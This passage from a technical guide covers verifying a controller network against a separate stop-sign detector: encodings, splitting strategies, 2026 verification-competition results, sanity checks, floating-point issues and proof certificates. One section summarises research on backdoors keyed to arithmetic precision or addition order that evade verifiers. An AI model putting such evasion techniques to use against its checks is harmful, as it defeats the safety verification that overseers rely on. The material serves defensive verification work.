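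The published tests closest to having an antecedent on g involve learned Lyapunov functions, like the one in LSNC-ReLU. The verifier must prove a property for all points that lie in both a large box and a level set of the learned function V. On two drone-control tasks, α,β-CROWN finished in about 22 and 29 hours with complete clipping, but did not finish within three days without clipping.

On *lsnc*, a competition benchmark about the same kind of stability, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96% but proved the same 40 properties. Clipping also uses constraints other than the level set, so the results don't measure how much the antecedent alone helps. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Kotha and colleagues tested a separate detector beside a controller.

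Both methods are now part of α,β-CROWN. CORA, another competition entrant, has a related procedure that repeatedly encloses the set of unsafe inputs.

INVPROP can compute, once, a region that encloses all the inputs at which g fires, and an engineer could then verify f on that region without g. The region may include inputs at which g doesn't fire, but a proof over it still covers every input at which g does. Kotha and colleagues used 40 straight boundaries to enclose the inputs that a small classifier accepts as familiar. The enclosure was 4.39 times the size of the true region, or 1.14 times when they split the input space into four parts.

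That would be useful for checking many controllers against one detector, but it works best for low-dimensional inputs. For high-dimensional inputs, Kotha and colleagues recommend boxes. A single box containing every picture with a stop sign would probably exclude very little, because almost any single pixel can be bright or dark in such a picture.

### Splitting the input region

If the bounds don't settle the query, the verifier divides it into smaller problems. Input splitting cuts the range of one input variable in two. On a merged graph, each cut applies to both networks at once, which restores some of the connection that intervals lose. Two cuts are enough to prove the two-pixel requirement with intervals alone:

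| Part of the square | Highest g | Lowest margin | Why there is no counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0.5 | −0.1 | −1 | the detector is silent |
| x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | the detector is silent |
| x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≥ 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.75 | the controller brakes |

Agate uses this combination of intervals and input splitting for its proofs, while searching for counterexamples in parallel. Its single-model encoding suits this method because Agate can finish each part of the input space as soon as the lower bound on the final output is positive, regardless of which network makes it positive.

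If the inputs are declared separately, the tool must split both copies together. If it restricts Xf[0] to at most 0.5 but leaves Xg[0] free, the highest value of g stays at 0.4 and the first part remains unresolved.

Input splitting works best with few inputs. Halving the range of each pixel in a 28 × 28 image just once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ parts. A generator in front of the networks can help, because the verifier then splits a few state and latent variables instead of hundreds of pixels.

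### Splitting ReLUs

For large ReLU networks, verifiers such as PyRAT split on ReLUs instead. If the example's verifier splits the detector's ReLU, the inactive branch gives g = −0.6 and is finished immediately. In the active branch, g is exactly x1 + x2 − 1.6, so the detector has no relaxation error. The best β is now 1.5, and the lower bound on the margin rises from 0.3 to 0.9.

The remaining gap to 1.1 comes from the controller's ReLU. The active branch and the antecedent together make that ReLU inactive, as in Marabou's preprocessing. But Zhou and colleagues note that existing implementations usually keep the hidden-layer bounds they computed at the start, because recomputing them in every branch takes a lot of computation. A tool that does this would still treat the controller's ReLU as unstable. Clipping updates the bounds, so a split in g can also simplify f.

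The encoding also affects which ReLUs the verifier splits. Many selection rules favour neurons whose relaxation error contributes most to the output bound. If the output is only the margin, every neuron in g has a coefficient of zero, so these rules do not favour any of them. The verifier may then keep splitting f, although no split in f can remove (0, 0), where the true margin is −1. Once the output includes −β·g or the maximum layer, the detector's neurons have non-zero coefficients and can be selected. At β = 3, the detector's ReLU can add an error of up to 1.5 to the bound, compared with 0.5 for the controller's, so a rule based on this error would split the detector's ReLU first.

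## Which verifiers accept such queries and how they did in the 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. In both tracks, α,β-CROWN came first, a new tool called Vibecheck second, and PyRAT third. Only six of the thirteen solved any query that existed solely in VNN-LIB 2.0, the version that allows several networks, so engineers who don't merge their networks first have fewer tools to choose from.

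### Support for VNN-LIB 2.0

The regular track contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, and the extended track contains the rest. Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 regular-track benchmarks came in both versions of the language. Four of the six extended-track benchmarks came only in version 2.0.

Teams submitted their tools by mid-July 2026, about seven months after version 2.0 was announced on *vnn-list*, the field's mailing list. The tools handled most of the 2.0 benchmarks but fell back to the 1.0 files when they encountered constructs they didn't recognise. A good score in the regular track is therefore weak evidence that a tool can read version 2.0. The four benchmarks without a 1.0 version are a better test because tools had no other files to fall back to. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

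Each of these four benchmarks had 50 instances, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. In the table, the first number is the number of proofs and the second is the number of counterexamples. A dash means the tool has no results for that benchmark, because it either did not enter or timed out on every instance.

| Tool | Isomorphic ACAS Xu | Monotonic ACAS Xu | Adaptive cruise control | Smart turn |
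|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 + 4 | 0 + 50 | 34 + 16 | 0 + 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 + 4 | 0 + 50 | 32 + 17 | 0 + 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 + 0 | 0 + 50 | 32 + 17 | – |
| CORA | 28 + 4 | 0 + 47 | – | – |
| NNV | – | 0 + 50 | 18 + 1 | – |
| n2v | – | – | 23 + 16 | – |

No tool lost points for a wrong answer on these benchmarks, but at least one cruise-control instance received conflicting answers. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of these instances, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found counterexamples to 17. That adds up to 51, which is more than the number of instances. The rules allow such a conflict when a counterexample meets the output conditions only within a small numerical tolerance.

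### The two ACAS Xu benchmarks with several networks

The original ACAS Xu benchmark has 45 networks, each with five outputs and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The output with the smallest value determines the advice to the pilot.

Ladner and colleagues had not received a description of either new benchmark when they published their report, so the names and network counts are the only evidence of what the benchmarks contain. "Isomorphic" matches the `isomorphic-to` keyword, which suggests that each query compares two networks with the same structure but different weights. The isomorphic benchmark lists 50 networks, so at least five come from outside the original set. "Monotonic" suggests monotonicity properties like those in NN4Sys, which need two copies of one network. The monotonic benchmark lists 31 networks.

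On the isomorphic benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, while PyRAT left 10 unsolved, Vibecheck 12 and CORA 18. The scores do not distinguish between timeouts, errors and "unknown" answers.

The same tools did much better on the original single-network benchmark, which had a similar time limit of 116 seconds. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all 186 instances, and CORA solved 184. The comparison is imperfect because the properties differ, but it suggests that a second network can make a query much harder, even when the networks are small and have five inputs each.

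PyRAT proved more isomorphic instances than Vibecheck but found none of the four counterexamples, all of which Vibecheck found. Running both would have solved at least 44 instances, versus 40 for PyRAT alone. An engineer who cannot use α,β-CROWN could therefore benefit from running both in parallel.

Every instance in the monotonic benchmark has a counterexample, so the benchmark tests whether a tool can read a query with several networks and find a violation, but not whether it can prove a relation between them. NNV found all 50 counterexamples, although it has no results on the isomorphic benchmark. It first runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs, which can expose a violation without any bounds on the two copies.

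Neither benchmark measures how much `equal-to` and `isomorphic-to` help, which would require running the same queries with and without the keywords. Neither benchmark has a merged version to compare with the separate declarations.

### Results on merged graphs

Six regular-track benchmarks put several components of a problem into one model file. Earlier sections described five of them. The sixth, cersyve, concerns neural safety certificates, networks that indicate which states of a control system are safe. Each model file contains the certificate and the system's dynamics, constraints and control policy. For every state within given bounds, the verifier must show that the certificate respects the constraints and that a system starting in the certified set stays there.

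| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | NNV | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | 21 | 8 + 12 | 8 + 12 | 8 + 11 | 4 + 12 | 0 + 11 | 0 + 7 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 59 + 1 | 59 + 1 | 59 + 1 | 59 + 1 | 59 + 1 | 59 + 1 |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 62 + 6 | 60 + 6 | 34 + 6 | 45 + 3 | 16 + 3 | – |
| LSNC-ReLU | 80 | 68 + 12 | 68 + 12 | 0 + 8 | – | 0 + 9 | – |
| NN4Sys | 194 | 194 + 0 | 184 + 0 | 163 + 0 | 121 + 0 | 31 + 0 | – |
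| cersyve | 12 | 6 + 6 | 6 + 6 | 5 + 6 | 6 + 6 | 1 + 4 | 5 + 6 |

α,β-CROWN solved 434 of the 436 instances and Vibecheck 422. PyRAT solved 301, NeuralSAT 257, NNV 135 and CORA 78. None of these six tools gave a wrong answer on these benchmarks. Half of the cersyve instances hold and half fail. The benchmark's designers supply a pre-trained and a fine-tuned certificate for each control task, so the split may simply separate the two versions.

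LinearizeNN was easy for most tools, and nine of them solved all 60 instances. It has only four inputs, so splitting the input region works well. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that searches for counterexamples and propagates bounds but does not branch, solved only 15. If one run of bound propagation gives no proof, an engineer should therefore try branching before changing the encoding.

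LSNC-ReLU, whose antecedent depends on a learned function, has 275 parameters, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties. NNV and PyRAT found some of the counterexamples but proved no properties. The average time limit was under half a minute, so other tools might do better with more time.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed LSNC-ReLU and had already worked on this kind of problem. According to the tool descriptions in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the clipping method was new in the team's 2025 entry and could cut the total running time on learned Lyapunov functions by more than half. Part of α,β-CROWN's lead may therefore come from its developers' familiarity with the benchmark.

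The tools also differ in how well they handle nonlinear functions. On ml4acopf, the power-grid benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 instances and Vibecheck solved 66. NeuralSAT came next with 48.

These problems have few free inputs, and their parameter counts are a poor guide to their difficulty. The cGAN models have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and two tools solved 20 of the 21 instances. LSNC-ReLU has six inputs, and cersyve has between two and six. In the distribution-shift benchmark, only the distortion varies, and six tools solved all 72 instances.

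A stop-sign query over every possible 28 × 28 picture has 784 free pixels, and none of the merged benchmarks resembles it. Restricting the query to pictures close to one photograph makes it more like an ordinary robustness benchmark, where verifiers can handle very large networks. For example, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. But such a proof covers only the pictures near the chosen photograph, so a project would need many proofs and would still leave some pictures uncovered.

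### No benchmark with a separate detector

Ladner and colleagues describe 23 benchmarks, none of which pairs a checked network with a separately trained detector. The other seven have no description, and nothing in their names suggests a detector in an antecedent. The discriminator in cGAN comes closest, but it was trained against its generator, so it lacks the independence that Xie and colleagues recommend.

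The competition tests networks that could serve as detectors, but only on their own. One benchmark uses a reduced version of YOLOv2, an object detector, on 52 × 52 colour pictures. When the picture changes slightly, at least one bounding box must still identify the same object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances, and Vibecheck and NeuralSAT proved 64 each.

Another benchmark uses *binarised* traffic-sign classifiers, whose weights or activations can only be −1 or 1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 instances, and no tool proved that any instance holds. Some of the other nine may also be false, so the lack of proofs doesn't show that proofs are impossible, but anyone who can choose the detector's architecture has good reason to avoid binarised networks.

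Results from outside the competition also don't show how well current tools would handle a full-size detector beside a controller. Xie and colleagues used very small networks, and Mangal and colleagues left CLIP's image encoder out of their queries. A project should therefore test the tools on small versions of both networks before it commits to a design.

### How far to trust the answers

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright gave no wrong answers in the regular track. Wrong answers here include sat answers without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN and CORA gave one each, ACT 10, SuperSimple 14, nnenum 58 and NeuralSAT 94, 86 of them on the safeNLP benchmark. Agate gave 955. Its developer attributes these to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, and has since fixed it.

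The organisers usually learn that a proof is wrong only when another tool finds a counterexample, so a lack of recorded errors is weaker evidence for a tool's proofs than for its counterexamples. On the vision-transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, taking about a second for each, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the instances where an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. ACT gave wrong answers on seven of the eight distribution-shift instances that have counterexamples. Its vision-transformer results need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

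Vibecheck also deserves some caution because its two developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and describe it as "vibe-coded". It solved 3,108 regular-track instances without a known error, but 1,947 of those answers were proofs, where errors are hardest to detect. For a safety requirement, it would be sensible to confirm a Vibecheck proof with an older tool.

Some tools can answer unsat without a proof. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples, and its developer says that its unsat answers are unsound. On cGAN, it answered all 21 instances and got two wrong. NNV and n2v include a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so users need to know which method produced an answer.

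### What each tool offers

The table lists the tools most relevant to combined queries. The third column shows how many of the 100 instances each tool solved in the two ACAS Xu benchmarks with several networks. *Star sets*, which NNV and n2v use, describe a region by linear constraints on a set of variables.

| Tool | Main method | Several networks | Practical points |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with branch and bound | 100 | supports many nonlinear functions; needs a Gurobi licence for some problems |
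| PyRAT | zonotopes with branch and bound | 90 | closed source; free academic licence |
| Vibecheck | bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming | 88 | very new; needs Gurobi |
| CORA | zonotopes with input and neuron splitting | 79 | needs MATLAB |
| NNV | star sets | 50, all counterexamples | needs MATLAB |
| n2v | star sets and zonotopes | no results | open source; solved 39 instances of another 2.0-only benchmark |
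| NeuralSAT | clause learning with bounds | did not enter | needs no tuning; use a merged graph |
| Agate | intervals with input splitting | no results | merges networks automatically; still an early version |
| SobolBox | sampling and optimisation | did not enter | reads only VNN-LIB 1.0; useful for finding counterexamples |

Marabou is missing because it was not ranked in 2026, or in 2025 according to Kaulen and colleagues. The competition therefore provides no recent comparison between the SMT encoding that Xie and colleagues used and the leading bound-propagation tools. Marabou can still independently check results on small networks because it uses a different method.

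Competition scores also reflect expert tuning, since participants choose the settings for their own tools. The organisers aim to reduce this tuning in future years. The six leading tools in the regular track all ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a 24 GB graphics card, so a tool may do much worse with default settings on a laptop. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no parameter tuning, which could make it a convenient starting point for a merged graph, as long as another tool confirms any proof.

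### Choosing a route

Several rows of the next table can apply to the same query. For a stop-sign detector and a controller with different architectures, a merged graph and α,β-CROWN are the obvious starting point. If the query times out, reducing the number of free inputs is likely to help more than trimming the networks. The last column shows whether each recommendation is based on competition results or on how the encodings work.

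| Feature of the query | Suggested route | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| f and g have different architectures | merged graph; α,β-CROWN, then Vibecheck | 434 and 422 of 436 merged instances, none with a separate detector |
| The same network twice, or two networks with the same structure | separate declarations with `equal-to` or `isomorphic-to`; α,β-CROWN, then PyRAT with Vibecheck | the two ACAS Xu benchmarks |
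| Dense ReLU networks with up to a few hundred neurons | add Marabou or a mixed-integer program as an independent check | Xie and colleagues' experiments; no 2026 results for Marabou |
| Large networks with few free inputs | merged graph and a tool that splits the input region | cGAN and LinearizeNN |
| Large networks with every pixel free | search for counterexamples first, then restrict the region or add a generator | no comparable merged benchmark |
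| Sigmoid, sine or quadratic functions | merged graph; α,β-CROWN or Vibecheck | ml4acopf |
| Vision transformers | α,β-CROWN, with many timeouts likely | 123 of 200 instances |
| Binarised detector | search for counterexamples; retrain g with ReLU if a proof is necessary | no proofs on 45 instances |
| Up to about ten violation cases | one query per case | tighter relaxations and easy parallel runs |
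| Dozens of cases or more | one query with nested "and" and "or", or maximum and minimum layers | avoids repeating the work on g |
| Exact linear input link | a layer in front of each network | preserves the shared input during bound propagation |
| Approximate input link | an extra bounded error input in the merged graph | covers the tolerance without separate pictures |

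## Checking that the query is right and reading the answer

Most of the mistakes described so far still produce a valid query, so the verifier runs normally and returns an answer to the wrong question. A few short checks before the main run can find many of these mistakes.

### Before the main run

A good first check is to run the same images through the merged file and the two original networks and compare every output. Large differences point to swapped outputs, a transposed image or an operator whose meaning changed in a version conversion. Differences around the seventh significant digit are normal in single precision, because the merged file may add numbers in a different order.

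Some test pictures cannot reveal certain faults, such as swapped outputs. In the two-pixel example, brake and go both equal 1 at (1, 0), so testing this point would not reveal a swap between them. At (0, 0) the three outputs are 0, 1 and −0.6, so any reordering changes the result. If the merged graph contains property layers, a few lines of ordinary code should also check the requirement on the original networks' outputs. The graph's final output should be zero or negative on exactly the pictures where this code finds a violation.

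Next, the engineer can replace f with a controller that is known to fail and check that the query returns sat. Subtracting 2 from the brake output gives such a controller. Brake is then negative wherever the detector fires, while go is 0, so the correct query returns sat and one with the two outputs swapped returns unsat. Setting the brake output to 0 everywhere is a weaker test, because brake and go then tie wherever the detector fires, and the query returns sat even if someone has swapped them.

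Smaller violations make a stricter test. The smallest margin in the example is 1.1, so subtracting 1 from brake should leave the answer at unsat, while subtracting 1.2 should change it to sat, with counterexamples filling a small triangle next to (0.6, 1) that covers 1% of the square. If the answer is still unsat after subtracting 1.2, something is excluding real counterexamples, such as neuron bounds that are too narrow. For a real controller, nobody knows the smallest margin in advance, but the engineer can measure the margin on a recorded picture where the detector fires and subtract slightly more.

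The third check reverses the consequent and leaves everything else alone. The query now asks for a picture where the detector fires and the controller does brake. The pair of answers helps to identify the fault:

| Encoding | Original query | Reversed query |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | unsat | sat |
| Someone forgot to negate the consequent | sat | unsat |
| Someone negated inside the implication | sat | sat |
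| The detector cannot fire in the region | unsat | unsat |

These patterns apply to a controller that meets the requirement. A controller that never brakes when the detector fires also gives sat and then unsat, so the engineer has to look at the counterexample as well.

The last row should have its own query, containing only the region, g and the condition g(x) ≥ 0. This query leaves out f, so it usually runs much faster than the main query. If the answer is unsat, the requirement holds for every controller, so proving it shows nothing about the one being checked. This probably happened with Xie and colleagues' traffic-sign proofs. It is more likely when the region is small. If each pixel may differ from 0.5 by at most 0.1, the total brightness never exceeds 1.2, but the example's detector needs 1.6 to fire. When the antecedent has several conditions, the query should include all of them,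 because two detectors may each be able to fire but never on the same picture.

If the solver answers sat here, the picture it returns may be random noise. A recorded picture of a stop sign that lies in the region and makes the detector fire is better evidence, and finding one doesn't require a solver.

Finally, the engineer should use a script to check whether the input link's constraints allow each pair of inputs in a sample recorded from the deployed system. A single rejected pair means the link is too strict. If 3,000 independent pairs all pass, the share of rejected pairs in similar conditions is probably below 0.1%, though rare exceptions can remain.

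A query with no link would also pass this test, so the script should shuffle the pairs too, combining the controller's input from one moment with the detector's input from another. The link should reject most of these combinations.

### When the answer is sat

A counterexample is easy to check because anyone can run the networks on it. Roy and colleagues define a sat answer in VNN-LIB 2.0 as one tensor for every declared input, so the outputs have to be computed again anyway. I would suggest this order:

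1. Check that the returned inputs satisfy the region and the link.
2. Run the original f and g on them, and check that g fires and f fails to brake.
3. Pass the source picture through the deployed preprocessing and both deployed networks.
4. Look at the picture.

The false counterexample from the running example shows why the first step matters. Suppose the query omits the link between the two networks' inputs, and the solver returns (0, 0) for the controller and (1, 1) for the detector. A script that runs each network on its own picture will confirm the violation, but neither picture violates the requirement when both networks are run on it. The fault is the missing link, and neither network needs retraining.

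If the inputs pass the first step but the networks don't reproduce the violation, the solver may have returned a point from a relaxation. In the linear program with bounds of −2 and 2 on both ReLUs, the smallest margin occurs at (0.2, 0). The program gives the detector's ReLU an output of 0.6 there, but the real output is 0 and the detector doesn't fire. A verifier should report such a point as "unknown" at most, so a sat answer here suggests a bug in the verifier or, as with Agate, in the code that writes the counterexample file.

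A violation that disappears only in the third step usually comes from a difference in preprocessing or from rounding. Printing can also introduce rounding errors. A single-precision number needs nine significant digits to be converted to text and back without changing, and a double-precision number needs 17.

If the violation survives all three steps, the engineer checks whether the picture contains a stop sign. If it does, the controller has a fault. If it contains a red balloon, the detector is wrong, and the engineer can retrain it or raise its threshold. Either change alters the property, so the earlier proofs no longer apply. A picture of noise is harder to classify, because the controller has violated the requirement as written, but the engineer may prefer to add an autoencoder to the antecedent instead of training the controller to brake for noise.

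### Counterexamples on the boundary

Competition organisers face the same problem with thousands of counterexamples, and they changed their rule for accepting them in 2026. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the constraints to within a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that a competition could in principle accept both one tool's proof of the original property and another tool's counterexample to the relaxed version.

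For example, suppose the tolerance is 0.0001 and the example's brake output is lower by 1.09997. The smallest margin is then 0.00003, so unsat is correct. But the old rule would also have accepted x = (0.5999, 1.0001), where the detector's score is exactly 0 and the margin is −0.00002, even though the second pixel is slightly brighter than the query allows.

Under the 2026 rule, inputs must satisfy the specification exactly, so this counterexample fails. The organisers then compute the outputs in a fixed environment (ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU, without GPU acceleration). If the outputs satisfy the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct. If they miss by at most 10⁻⁴, it is "correct with tolerance", which earns full points but cannot count as evidence against another tool's unsat answer. In the example, the counterexample (0.6, 1) would fall into this category, because its margin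 is only 0.00003 above zero.

Two tools can therefore still earn points for opposite answers. But the organisers no longer treat an approximate counterexample as a refutation, which seems the right compromise to me. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that another runtime could classify a borderline counterexample differently.

Projects can apply the same rule, using their own deployed runtime as the reference. A result that passes only when a tolerance is allowed is best recorded as unresolved. The practical response is usually to improve the controller, because a car with a margin of 0.00003 is too close to failing whichever answer is correct.

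### When the answer is unsat

An unsat answer comes with no picture to inspect, so the engineer has to know what the proof depends on.

| The proof depends on | In the two-pixel example | Something it would not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Region | both pixels lie between 0 and 1 | a brightness correction that produces values above 1 |
| Thresholds | the detector fires at a score of 0 | a later update that lowers the threshold to −0.1 |
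| Input link | both networks read the same picture | a detector that runs one video frame behind the controller |
| Arithmetic | exact real numbers | single-precision arithmetic in the car |
| Solver | its code is correct | a bug in an operator that one of the networks uses |

The record of a proof should include the exact model files, the query, the solver version and its settings. Roy and colleagues also stress recording the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions, which people sometimes omit. By design, a VNN-LIB 2.0 query does not name an ONNX version, so the query file alone does not determine what the operators compute.

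### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

A proof over the real numbers doesn't account for rounding in the deployed networks, and even tiny rounding errors can change whether a detector fires. At (0.7, 0.9), the example's score is exactly 0 in real arithmetic, so the detector fires. If the network adds the two pixels first and then the bias, double precision gives about 10⁻¹⁶ and the detector still fires, but single precision gives about −10⁻⁷ and the detector doesn't fire.

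The opposite error, where the exact score is slightly below zero but the deployed score rounds up to zero, is dangerous because the detector fires on a picture that the proof doesn't cover. The remedy is to leave some room at both thresholds. With g(x) ≥ −0.001 in the antecedent, the smallest margin falls only from 1.1 to 1.099. The consequent can likewise require a margin above 0.001 instead of above zero. To choose how much room to leave, an engineer can run the networks in single and double precision on many pictures and take several times the largest difference between the outputs. This is a sensible estimate for ordinary networks, but it isn't a proven bound.

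Exact equalities in the input link are fragile for a similar reason. A mixed-integer solver typically accepts an equality that is off by about a millionth, and a weight of 10,000 in the detector would turn that error into 0.01. When the link is a plain copy, the engineer can replace the detector's returned input with the controller's and rerun both networks.

When the link is a calculation, an exact solution may not exist. The exact average of 0.7 and 0.9, as single precision stores them, needs 25 binary digits, but single precision has only 24. An exact link between single-precision inputs therefore excludes this pair, although the deployed system rounds the average and continues. A small tolerance or a preprocessing layer avoids the problem.

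Declaring the tensors as `real` in VNN-LIB 2.0 records that the author has accepted all of this, but does not cause it. Declaring them as `float32` makes the query stricter, but does not change how a solver calculates. Even the stricter query is not fully defined, because ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group began writing one for part of ONNX in 2024, and Roy and colleagues report that it has not announced a release date.

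*No Soundness in the Real World* shows how far a deployed network can be designed to depart from its real-number version. The paper distinguishes theoretical soundness, where a verifier correctly bounds the exact output, from practical soundness, where it bounds every output that the deployed network can produce. Its attacks use the fact that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, so a neuron that computes this sum can be used to detect the machine's precision. Other neurons can be used to detect the order of additions, which can depend on the hardware, the software library and even the number of images in a batch.

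The researchers added such neurons to a digit classifier as backdoor triggers. On a graphics processor, one of the networks misclassified nearly every digit when it processed one picture at a time, but reached its normal accuracy of 98.11% when it processed ten. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, which is part of α,β-CROWN. All of them missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of three backdoors based on the order of addition.

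This kind of backdoor is a realistic threat when the detector comes from an outside supplier. An engineer who trains both networks has little reason to expect one, and the hardest such backdoor never activated in the eight environments the researchers tried. A combined query has an extra weakness, because f and g may run on different processors while the merged graph runs on one. The paper concludes that bound propagation can be practically sound if the deployed system always adds numbers in the same known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. Keeping the hardware, library and batch size fixed is therefore a worthwhile precaution.

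Another option is to verify the program that runs the networks. A C program can call both networks and assert that the car brakes if the detector fires. A software verifier can then check the assertion using floating-point rules. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight such tools on 912 tasks. Without extra models of the mathematical library, CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but it also reported 121 violations that do not exist. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750 tasks. For now, this approach is realistic only for very small networks.

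### Bugs in the solver

A theoretically sound method can still have bugs in its code, and these are hard to notice because nobody knows the correct answer to most difficult problems. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created problems with known answers by training networks to fail at chosen points and behave correctly almost everywhere else. The benchmark's 26 small networks contain 206 hidden counterexamples, and strong automated attacks found none of them. In the two networks they examined more closely, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classified correctly.

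Three of the four verifiers they tested claimed false proofs:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of a picture with its average. With ReLU splitting, each tool "proved" 10 of the 20 false properties.
- The 2023 version of Marabou did so on a tanh network and on vision transformers. Its developers suspected the interaction with Gurobi, but the cause remained unknown.
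- PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, although neither supported the vision transformers.

The first two tools both failed because they use the auto_LiRPA library. The library treated pooling patches as if they never overlapped, and gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers have fixed the bug. An input link that smooths a picture with overlapping averages could have triggered the same error, even if neither f nor g contained a layer with overlapping pooling.

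A second tool's confirmation of a proof adds much less confidence than it appears to if both tools share the code for computing bounds. NeuralSAT would have confirmed α,β-CROWN's false proofs, and SuperSimple also uses the same bound library, auto_LiRPA. PyRAT or Marabou would be a more independent choice.

The competition now includes tests of this kind. Every instance in its 2025 version of SoundnessBench was sat, so an unsat answer probably indicates a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues note. SAT ReLU has 100 instances with known answers, 50 sat and 50 unsat. Because these benchmarks use one network per query, they cannot reveal a bug in how a tool links two inputs. The engineer should test for that with the planted violations described above, and repeat the tests whenever the solver version changes.

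### Proof certificates

A certificate lets a small separate program check an unsat answer. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that verifiers are usually too complex to verify, so it is easier to verify the checker. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) points out that checking certificates is especially useful for tools like Vehicle and CAISAR, which pass their queries to solvers and rely on the answers.

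*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form. The certificate is a tree that copies the solver's case splits, and each leaf has a vector of numbers that proves its case impossible. The two-pixel example needs only one leaf. Here a and b are the ReLU outputs of the detector and the controller:

| Inequality | Meaning | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + 0.5·x2 − b ≤ 0 | the controller fails to brake | 1 |
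| b + x2 − 1 ≤ 0 | upper line of the controller's ReLU | 1 |
| 0.6 − a ≤ 0 | the detector fires | 3 |
| a − 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 ≤ 0 | upper line of the detector's ReLU | 3 |
| x1 − 1 ≤ 0 | the first pixel is at most 1 | 0.5 |

When we multiply each inequality by its number and add the results, every variable cancels, leaving 0.3 ≤ 0. This is impossible, so no counterexample exists. The checker only has to confirm the two upper lines and do the arithmetic. It needs no special rule for two networks, because the inequalities from f and g are in the same list.

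Larger queries need proof trees with more leaves. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) states that the size of Marabou's proofs depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A large detector could therefore make the proof too big to store, even if the solver finishes.

Marabou produces certificates with the option `--prove-unsat`, but Isac notes that this does not work in split-and-conquer mode, which divides a query among several workers. Marabou's original checker is also part of Marabou. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier based on Marabou that writes proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, so that an independent program can check them, and reports valid proofs in the vast majority of cases.

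Support for combined queries is less developed. VNN-LIB has no certificate format yet, though Roy and colleagues have received a proposal for one. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs of unsat results as a longer-term goal for the competition. Someone who needs a certificate today can build the query through Marabou's Python interface, ideally trying proof production on a small version of both networks first.

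A certificate also covers only the constraints that the solver received, so it would not reveal a mistake in the encoding, such as neurons in f and g that share a variable. The checks at the start of this section are necessary even with a certified proof.

### Faults, symptoms and tests

| Fault | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped outputs or transposed pixels | merged and original outputs differ | run both on pictures where all the outputs differ |
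| Error in the negation | sat, but the car brakes or the detector is silent in the counterexample | reverse the consequent |
| Detector cannot fire in the region | unsat for every controller | query g alone |
| Neuron variables shared by mistake, or bounds too narrow | unsat despite a planted violation | lower the brake output until a known picture fails |
| Missing input link | each network confirms the counterexample, but on different pictures | compare the inputs; try shuffled pairs |
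| Input link too strict | unsat, although recorded pairs break the link | check recorded pairs |
| Point from a relaxation | the original networks do not reproduce the violation | run f and g on the returned inputs |
| Wrong preprocessing | the violation disappears in the deployed system | start again from the source picture |
| Rounding | a score or margin is almost zero, and its sign depends on the precision | rerun in the deployed runtime; leave room at the thresholds |
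| Detector error | the violation is real, but the picture has no stop sign | inspect the picture |
| Controller error | the violation is real, and the picture has a stop sign | retrain f and run the query again |
| Solver bug | unsat on a problem with a known counterexample | use a second tool with separate code, or check a certificate |
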